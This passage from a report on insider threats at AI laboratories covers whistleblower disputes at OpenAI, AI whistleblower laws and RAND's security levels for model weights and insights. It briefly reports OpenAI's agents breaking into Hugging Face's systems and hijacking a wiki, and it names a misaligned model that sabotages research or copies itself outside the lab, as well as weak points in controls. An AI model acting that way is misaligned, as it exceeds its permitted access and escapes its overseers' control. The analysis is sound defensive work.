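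The alleged leak was a different document, which set out ideas about how to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most work as well as people can. Aschenbrenner had sent it to three outside researchers for comments about six months before his dismissal. He said that he had removed anything sensitive and that colleagues often shared drafts this way. By his account, the only secret the company could identify in it was a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI had publicly given the Superalignment team a four-year deadline in July 2023, so that date would have surprised few people.

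OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the security concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure. He does not deny sharing the document, so the dispute is over how sensitive it was and whether the memo made the punishment harsher. Only he has described the conversation about the memo, and settling the matter would require OpenAI's records.

### The hacker in the staff forum

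The same New York Times article revealed that in early 2023 a hacker broke into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work. The hacker took details about the design of the company's technology but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

Executives told the staff and the board about the hack in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual with no link to a foreign government. That may have been right, but a private individual can still sell what he finds, and engineers discussing their methods could easily have written down a valuable algorithmic insight.

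OpenAI said it had dealt with the intrusion before Aschenbrenner joined. If so, the intrusion did not prompt his memo to the board, and there may have been another incident that the company has not described. The public learned about the forum intrusion more than a year after staff did, and only because two people spoke anonymously to a newspaper.

### The exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

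In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the promise, could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. The Decoder reported that OpenAI did not dispute that these clauses existed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to handle AGI responsibly, refused to sign. He put nearly $2 million of shares at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents that included the threat and had Altman's signature. Within days OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's earned shares and released most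 former employees from the ban on criticizing the company. It kept the ban only where it had also agreed not to criticize the former employee.

The ban did little to protect secrets, because ordinary confidentiality agreements already covered them. Kokotajlo could say that OpenAI was unprepared for AGI without revealing how it trained a model. A laboratory can therefore drop such bans without making itself much less secure.

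In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Six of them signed anonymously.

The letter asked companies to stop banning criticism and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. It accepted that companies should protect their trade secrets, but asked them not to punish staff who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

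Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes how, when idealistic staff speak out, technology companies often break up their team and announce that the team's work is now everyone's responsibility. OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team a few weeks before the letter.

### Three more dismissals in 2026

At the end of September 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its records for six days. Korbak was METR's technical contact, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

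OpenAI said an internal inquiry had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026) reports that the company called it a "breach of trust".

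Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking to the press and say they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. Korbak was working under policies that the company was still writing during the investigation. Balesni was trying to get several companies to agree to keep their models' written reasoning readable, so that people could monitor it. He says board members and senior executives knew about this, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

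Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and says she asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it. The department did not, and she opened a sensitive message by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes.

NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their contact with an outside evaluator. A research leader told staff in a memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Korbak said the company told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. METR declined to comment.

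OpenAI could easily check some of this. Its email records should show when Wang opened the message and when she reported it. Korbak's messages to METR should show whether he sent anything outside the scope of the investigation. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, the company had a legitimate worry, since such details could help an attacker. But a real breach by one of the three would not show that OpenAI treated all of them fairly.

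### When the search for leakers deters warnings

OpenAI has an insider-risk team, which is supposed to stop model weights and other secrets from reaching outsiders. In 2025 the company dismissed some of the team's members, according to a report in The Information that Zafar summarises in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*. OpenAI confirmed the changes and said it needed to adapt to a wider range of threats as it grew. There was no suggestion that the dismissed staff had leaked anything. It is unclear how many people left or how large the team is now.

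An employee preparing a warning can look much like a thief to an insider-threat team. She may read documents from other projects, keep copies in case the company denies everything, and contact a lawyer or journalist through an encrypted app. Software that flags this behaviour will flag both whistleblowers and thieves, and investigators may have to read a whistleblower's messages to tell them apart. An anonymous reporting channel does not solve this if the report describes a document that only six people have opened.

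Vague rules make the problem worse. Korbak and colleagues write that if conduct that was normal last month can now get someone fired, everyone has to guess what is allowed. A cautious researcher would then avoid even permitted conversations with outside evaluators. Fortune (2024) reported that Kokotajlo had already complained of a "chilling effect" on publishing research about AGI's risks. All these people had quarrelled with OpenAI, and it is hard to measure how many others kept quiet.

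OpenAI has good reason not to let raising a safety concern protect staff from dismissal, because a spy could raise one to avoid being fired. It may also be unable to publish its evidence without revealing the secrets involved. It could still give dismissed staff written reasons and let someone outside management review the decision, which would help honest employees more than spies.

### What the law protects

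California passed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, in September 2025. The European Union relies on its general whistleblower directive of 2019, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI, but senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025.

| | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | EU directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
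|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, trainees and job applicants | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they may report | Dangers from a "catastrophic risk"; violations of SB 53's safety rules | Breaches of the AI Act | Security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI; violations of federal law; failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger |
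| To whom | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues able to investigate | Employer, national authorities, the EU's AI Office; the public in limited cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, colleagues able to act |
| What is left out | Contractors, the press, outside safety groups, smaller dangers that break no law | Dangers that break no EU law; probably most staff employed outside the EU | The press, outside safety groups, staff of outside evaluators, violations of state law |

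SB 53 sets a high threshold for dangers that break no law. California's Labor Code section 1107 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also fall into a listed category, such as an AI system carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The Hugging Face break-in was serious, but someone who had predicted it might have struggled to show that it could cause that much harm.

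LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that all employees are protected if they report a violation of the law itself, but that it is unclear which employees count as responsible for safety incidents. An engineer who notices a danger by chance may therefore not know whether she is covered. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before passing it, according to a California State Assembly analysis, although many contractors have access to models.

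The law also requires large developers to let these employees report anonymously inside the company. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says the company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and summarise reports for its officers and directors every quarter. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that an officer or director accused in a report does not receive the summary.

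The federal bill would fit Aschenbrenner's memo much better, because it covers security lapses that could let a foreign entity acquire advanced AI. Under SB 53, he would have had to connect weak security to a catastrophe or to a broken legal duty. Neither text names the board, so he would have had to argue that directors had authority over him or could investigate the problem. That argument seems reasonable, but a company's lawyers could dispute it.

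An employee who won a case under the bill would get her job back and double the pay she had lost. No contract could waive these rights. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want it to cover shares explicitly, since these can be worth far more than a salary and staff risked losing them under OpenAI's exit agreements. They also object to the requirement that a company failed "to appropriately respond" to a danger, because the company could cite any token response in its defence.

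One proposal would have courts presume retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the company can prove otherwise. Sayidali and colleagues describe a case where that might matter. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders have no good way to tell who is right.

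In June 2026, two of the bill's sponsors proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A broader draft bill that month, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also has a section on whistleblowers. All three were still proposals in August. Smulison points out in *The Future of AI Regulation* that workers in nuclear energy and aviation already have clear federal protection.

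It is unclear whether any of this would have helped the three researchers OpenAI fired in 2026. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI whom Nolan quotes, knows of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety groups, and thinks there probably should not be one. He adds that this does not make the dismissals right.

### Confidential reports and public warnings

Confidential reporting keeps sensitive details from spies and rivals, whereas a public description of a weakness in a laboratory's monitoring would help anyone who wanted to exploit it. A regulator can also demand documents and hear both sides, while a journalist may see only what the source chose to copy. Sources may also copy far more than they need to support a warning, as Edward Snowden did.

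However, confidential channels only work if the person who receives a warning acts on it. Frits Veerman's employer ignored his warnings about A. Q. Khan. OpenAI's board knew about the forum intrusion, but the company did not tell the public. OpenAI changed its exit agreements after Vox exposed them. Nolan reports that in 2026 OpenAI knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and disclosed this only after independent researchers had found out.

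The letter from Korbak and colleagues is a less clear example. OpenAI publicly agreed with their recommendations and repeated its promise to give outside evaluators access. But OpenAI says it had already agreed in a memo to staff, sent the day before the three began posting on social media. The private letter may have been enough without the posts, although newspapers had been covering the dismissals for a week.

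There is little public evidence of how often staff used the new official channels in 2026, or what happened when they did. The EU's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish annual anonymised figures on reports made under SB 53. Those figures will show whether people use California's channel, but a low number could mean either that laboratories are safe or that staff are afraid to report.

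The EU's rule on public disclosure is probably the best compromise so far. It protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act in time, normally within three months, or if the public is in imminent danger. It also protects them if they have good reason to expect retaliation or a cover-up. Gitau and colleagues want a similar exception in the American bill. Three months is a long time in AI, so the exception for imminent danger would matter a great deal, but an employee who misjudged the danger could lose her job.

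Some of the conflict disappears if people disclose a problem without disclosing its technical details. In 2023, an OpenAI employee could have told the public that a hacker had got into the staff forum, without repeating anything the hacker had read there.

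## Controls on what one person can do at an AI laboratory

Besides protecting staff who report dangers, a laboratory needs to limit how much a dishonest employee can steal or change alone. RAND has published two scales, one for model weights and one for algorithmic insights, that match such limits to the attackers they should stop.

### RAND's two scales

RAND introduced the first scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Sella Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of gaining access to the weights. These range from guessing a password to a military takeover of the building. Five, including bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate, work mainly through people.

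The RAND study sorted attackers into five classes by how many people, how much time and how much money they have. Security level SL1 should stop the first class, SL2 the second, and so on up to SL5. Insiders first appear in the third class, alongside teams of ten professional hackers with up to $1 million. The two have little in common, but RAND expects defending against them to take a similar investment. SL2 does not cover insiders, although they are one of the biggest risks for a laboratory at that level.

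Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the second scale in July 2026. It keeps the same attacker classes and lists 44 attack vectors. Six are new and specific to insights, including former employees, skilful questioning and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The insight levels, ISL1 to ISL5, build on the measures for weights, but a laboratory can still aim for different levels, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights.

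| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures against insiders: weights | Measures against insiders: insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur, several days, $1,000 | Access only for relevant groups; a log of who opened the weights | None beyond those for weights |
| 2 | One skilled professional, several weeks, $10,000 | No weights on laptops; hardware login keys; logs nobody can edit | Need-to-know sharing; exit procedures; whistleblower protection |
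| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider | Caps on how many people have access; two-party approval; interfaces that resist copying | Formal compartments; screening of new staff; software that looks for unusual behaviour; no USB drives |
| 4 | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, state support | Output limits in hardware; encryption of weights in use; occasional integrity tests for staff | Two people for the most sensitive insights; compulsory holidays; travel rules; reporting of relationships |
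| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, state support | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters | Government-style clearance; nobody in two top compartments; no remote work; living quarters on site |

These levels are expert judgements, and neither study tested a real laboratory against real insiders. Only three of the 20 experts behind the second scale specialised in human intelligence, the threat that worried the group most. Experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the top ones. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

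The attacker classes may also become outdated quickly. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources. If software can do the work of several hackers, one person with $10,000 may soon belong in a higher class.

### A draft standard for the highest level

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out detailed requirements for the top level. It is a draft written for the Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier laboratories. The group wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. It is planning for a laboratory close to automating AI research, whose models a rival state would badly want to steal or sabotage.

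Every job in such a laboratory would have one of five sensitivity levels. All staff would fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the form for US government clearances, and investigators would also interview staff at the top two levels and their referees. Staff at level 3 would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Staff at level 4 would also have to give notice of travel, and those at level 5, who have custody of the model weights, would also face restrictions after they leave.

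The company would rescreen everyone every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Continuous monitoring would vary more, from periodic criminal record checks to close observation of what custodians do on sensitive systems.

The draft would let only custodians enter the most protected areas without an escort, and would require at least two authorised people to be present at all times. It would also ban microphones, cameras and wireless devices there. The ban would make it much harder to hide a recorder like the one at OpenAI, but only if executives met in such an area.

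Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can be good enough against a determined state. A company can use only the records the law lets it see, and these exclude intelligence files. Some rules also depend on employees being honest. Linwei Ding's contract with Google barred competing outside work, but he didn't mention his two companies.

The draft counts a misaligned AI model as another kind of insider, since it might sabotage research or copy itself outside the laboratory. Many of the same controls would apply, but this version contains none designed for AI.

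### Fewer people and second approvals

Taking access away from people who don't need it is the simplest control. At SL3, RAND would let 100 people run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits the output. Only 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and only 20 could make copies.

If each person with access has a 0.1% chance of turning disloyal in a given year, the chance that at least one of 100 people does so that year is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. With 20 people, it is about 2%.

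If people turn independently, requiring two people for every sensitive act reduces the risk further. The chance that at least two of the 100 turn in the same year is then 1 − 0.999^100 − 100 × 0.001 × 0.999^99, or about 0.5%. But recruitment and deception both break the assumption of independence. If a lone disloyal employee had a 10% chance of recruiting a colleague or tricking one into approving a request, the yearly risk would be about 1.4%, with roughly two-thirds of it coming from recruitment and trickery.

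The rule also weakens over time, because disloyal employees who aren't caught accumulate. If the same 100 people stayed for ten years and nobody caught any of them, the chance of having at least one disloyal person would reach 63%, and of having at least two, 26%. Ten years without detection is plausible, since Ana Montes spied for Cuba for 17 years.

A cap on the number of people with access excludes those whose access should already have been removed, but it does not stop someone like Klaus Fuchs, whose work required the secret. Caps are also hard to maintain. The NSA promised to cut its number of privileged users, but the number then rose. Some of RAND's experts insisted on a limit in the low tens, while others thought such a limit unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

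Two-party approval stops a person acting alone from committing theft or sabotage. RAND recommends requiring it for changes to security-related code as well as for access, and warns against leaving any way to force a change through without approval. If xAI's account of the May 2025 edit to Grok is right, someone bypassed this kind of review.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest splitting a cryptographic key between the approvers, so that neither part works alone and no administrator can waive the need for both. At least one approver for any operation on the weights would have to be a custodian. These measures don't help much if the second approver doesn't check the request or works for the first.

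### Limits on how fast data can leave

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave the lab's network, which makes model weights slow to steal because the files are so large. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending them all out would take about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, but about 93 days at one megabit a second, which would give security staff much longer to notice the theft.

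The thief may not need the full terabyte. RAND points out that a model often still works well with four bits for each weight, which would halve both transfer times. Part of a model might also be dangerous by itself. RAND therefore recommends assuming that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size. A tenth of a terabyte would take nine days to transfer at one megabit a second.

RAND's own example is far stricter, at 400 kilobytes an hour, a rate at which stealing a terabyte would take 285 years. Researchers need more than that, so the study suggests giving each approved researcher a gigabyte a month and capping the number of accounts at about 50. A researcher who used the whole allowance for theft would need more than eight years to take 100 gigabytes, but 50 accounts together could take that much in two months. The limit therefore works only if nobody can use colleagues' logins,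 as Edward Snowden did.

The draft SL5 standard builds the limit into hardware, so it should hold even if the attacker controls the software and no alarm goes off. The limit would slow a disloyal engineer, a hacker who had taken over her account or a model trying to copy itself. It would not stop anyone from carrying out a storage drive; preventing that takes guards and searches.

An egress limit can't stop an employee from leaking a short idea. The idea behind OpenAI's o1 is roughly "Reward the model for correct answers and let it reason at length first". That is 70 characters, which would take less than a second to send even at 400 kilobytes an hour. An employee could also say it over the telephone.

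### Chips that keep the weights encrypted

A laboratory can encrypt stored weights, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. On an ordinary server, an administrator who controls the main computer may be able to read the decrypted weights from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by keeping decrypted data where only the chip can reach it.

In Thiergart and colleagues' version, the AI chip first proves cryptographically that it is running approved firmware. It then receives the encrypted weights and blocks the main computer's access to the relevant memory before decrypting them. It encrypts the results before restoring that access. The chip runs only code with an approved signature.

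This would stop a system administrator or data-centre technician who maintains the machines without needing to see what is on them, but not a researcher with permission to run signed code or the person who controls the signatures. Current chips also have no defence against someone who combines several approved operations in an order that leaks the weights.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was the right next step, although it was not ready. It still had gaps in 2026, when the draft standard appeared. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, depend partly on the main processor for their protection, and vendors generally don't claim that their designs withstand physical attacks. New security features take years to design into a chip, so a laboratory that wants them by 2029 has to ask its suppliers for them now.

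### Logs that nobody can rewrite

RAND recommends, from SL2 up, logs that staff can add to but not edit, with hardware protection at SL4. A common way to reveal tampering is to store a mathematical fingerprint of the previous entry in each new one, so that changing an old entry makes the later fingerprints wrong. An administrator, or a manager in Peter Williams's position, could not then delete records of their own actions without detection.

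Logs deter people who plan to stay and would mind being identified, but they do little against someone who expects to be abroad before anyone reads them. Google's logs recorded Ding's uploads starting in May 2022, but apparently nobody looked for them until December 2023.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a legal analysis, argues that AI laboratories should log employees' questions to internal models, and the answers, in addition to file access. Companies in other industries log who opened which file, but an employee at an AI laboratory could ask an internal model for sensitive information that no file contains. Logs of these exchanges would also help to expose anyone who used AI agents to plant a hidden loyalty in a model.

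### Compartments

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalisation as the main way to protect insights. At ISL2, teams informally limit sensitive research to colleagues who need it. At ISL3, the company lists its compartments, gives them code names and has their members sign separate confidentiality agreements. At ISL4, encryption and operating systems enforce the boundaries, so even an administrator in one compartment can't open another compartment's files.

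OpenAI has tried something similar on a small scale. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that, while the company was developing o1, staff could discuss the project in shared offices only with colleagues the company had admitted to it.

Compartments work against people who gather secrets from outside their own jobs, as Snowden did from colleagues' network drives. They also limit what a planted recruit can learn. A researcher at the centre of a project will still know its main ideas and may understand them well enough to rebuild it elsewhere.

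An AI coding assistant that reads the whole codebase may show an employee information from a compartment she doesn't belong to. ISL4 bans assistants that run on outside computers, but one on the company's own machines could reveal the same information if it had the same access.

ISL4 also includes "canary traps", a form of deliberate misinformation. The company gives each person a slightly different version of a document, and if one version leaks, its wording identifies the source. A canary trap may catch someone who copies documents, but not someone who explains an idea in her own words. It would also give researchers reason to distrust what colleagues send them, a serious drawback in a job that depends on accurate results.

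### Vetting and exit procedures

Just Security recommends matching vetting to access. For most staff, a company would check only immigration status and government watch lists. People who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would face questions about foreign travel, contacts and business ties. The few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would go through vetting close to that for a government security clearance. This is sensible because a company can investigate 20 people much more thoroughly than 2,000.

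Californian law makes such investigations harder. An employer that buys a background report based on interviews must tell the employee what the investigation covers, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, since nobody wants to show a suspected spy the assessment. But the right to a copy lets innocent people correct mistakes, which matters because most of the people flagged by any imperfect test for something as rare as spying will be innocent, as the polygraph figures showed.

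Vetting is best at finding people who already have something to hide when they apply, such as secret payments from a foreign government. It would probably have missed Ding, who began looking for opportunities in China after Google had hired him. Compulsory holidays and job rotation, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add at ISL4, are better suited to catching someone who turns after being hired, because a substitute may notice irregularities that the usual employee has been covering up.

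Exit procedures matter because former employees are easy targets. The experts behind the second scale thought even amateurs could exploit them. When someone leaves, a laboratory can cancel their logins, recover their devices and search their recent transfers. Google could have found Ding's uploads through such a search, without a tip.

Searching people cannot stop them from taking away what they remember. The draft SL5 standard restricts what custodians may do after they leave, but a California company could not normally stop a former custodian from joining a rival.

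### What the companies promise

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which it applies to its more capable models, does not cover insiders who can even request access to systems that process the weights. They fall under an exclusion for "sophisticated" insiders that took effect in May 2025 and was unchanged in August 2026. The standard's list of attackers to stop, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), includes "internal employees" as well as criminal hackers and corporate spies. But with the exclusion, the insiders it still covers are mainly employees who would have to break into those systems first.

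The same evaluation criticises Anthropic for giving only a vague estimate of how much it will spend on protecting its models, and no threshold that outsiders could check. Anthropic has said it expects to need a higher standard of security that can resist theft by states if AI begins to speed up AI research dramatically.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly. The 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework recommend security in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks. They recommend SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. Google says its own adoption may depend on whether other developers do the same.

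OpenAI said in 2024 that access to storage holding sensitive research weights required approval from several people. In June 2025 it said it used access controls, egress controls and monitoring, and had a dedicated insider-risk programme. These statements describe its practice, which it could change more easily than a formal commitment.

Most estimates of the security level that laboratories have reached are indirect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice does not reach SL5 and probably won't before AI research is automated. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, the leading American company is still working towards SL3 in early 2026.

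The best evidence may be Anthropic's own statement in August 2026 that no frontier developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders. RAND's definition of SL3 includes insiders with significant access, so if Anthropic is right, no frontier laboratory fully meets SL3, though some may have many of the recommended measures in place.

### What governments require and offer

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has the most specific rules on insiders. The code is voluntary, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, and signing is a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. Under the code, developers of the most capable models must set a security goal that covers insider threats. They must also run background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights, or adopt other measures that achieve the same purpose.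 A company could follow all of these rules and still be unable to stop someone entrusted with the weights who is determined to misuse that access.

In the United States, the annual defence act passed in December 2025 required the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering insider threats, theft and tampering. The framework would bind a laboratory only through its defence contracts.

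In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, stage mock attacks, improve the security of data centres and help with vetting.

The vetting offer could fill the gap that worries the SL5 task force. Just Security suggests that the government could withhold sensitive findings and send the laboratory only a recommendation about access. This would avoid the problem with California's disclosure rules, but someone refused access might never learn why and would have little chance to challenge an error.

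The director of national intelligence also leads the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's AI task force. Officials publicly linked the force to the arrest in the OpenAI recorder case, but an arrest comes after the damage, which vetting and controls might prevent.

The US government has also shown how disruptive a badly designed control can be. On 12 June 2026, a week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including those in the United States, access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Just Security reports that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access to them. The order kept loyal foreign staff from their work until the department lifted it on 30 June, and it did nothing to reduce the risk from American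 insiders.

### Slower research, lost recruits and powerful gatekeepers

Second approvals take fairly little staff time. If 100 researchers each needed five approvals a week, and each approval took a colleague ten minutes, the total would be about 83 hours a week, or roughly two full-time jobs. Waiting for approval is probably a bigger problem, because researchers often need one result before they can plan the next experiment.

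The draft SL5 standard would slow researchers much more. It bans interactive programming in the enclaves that hold the weights, so a researcher would have to submit tested and signed code each time instead of typing a command, looking at the result and trying another. Each enclave must also fit in one building, and staff would have to move any large amount of data on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this might make it impossible to train a single model across several sites.

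Restrictions on access to model weights could hinder alignment research more than most other work. Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal workings to understand why it behaves as it does. RAND notes that popular software for this work gives users full access to the weights, which its SL3 benchmark forbids. A laboratory could rebuild the tools or let a few researchers use them on an isolated network. If it did neither, protecting the model from theft would make it harder to find out whether the model was safe.

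Experts in the workshop for the second scale disagreed about whether particular secrets justified strict security, but they generally did not dispute the threat or the drawbacks of such security. ISL5 seems hard to justify for insights that become outdated within months. The case for SL5 is much stronger for the weights of a model that could automate AI research, since a thief could use them immediately.

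Strict rules would also drive some people away. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Many would hesitate to join a laboratory that might suddenly lock them out, and few people of any nationality want to live at work and give up foreign travel. If only one laboratory adopted such rules, some of its staff would probably move to less secure competitors and take their knowledge with them. If all laboratories in a country adopted them, fewer staff would leave for domestic competitors, but researchers could still move abroad.

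The people who run the controls gain power over everyone else. At SL4, RAND would give the security team authority to put security ahead of what other parts of the company want. Custodians could delay any work on the weights, which would make them obvious recruits for a foreign state. Security staff would have files on their colleagues' debts and relationships, and could use the logs to find out who had spoken to a journalist. The draft SL5 standard lets a company's chief security officer certify the company's own buildings, although it questions whether that would mean much.

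Executives who can dismiss the custodians can still bypass them, so someone outside the company may need a say. The June memorandum partly provides for this by directing agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable or materially change an AI system the military relies on without the government's knowledge and approval. That would make it harder for a chief executive to tamper secretly with such a system, but it could also delay an urgent safety fix, and it does not restrain the government itself.

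A laboratory can reduce the insider threat by dividing control over access and logs. The people who grant access should not also keep the logs, and at least one person who reads the logs should report to the board or an outside auditor instead of the chief executive.
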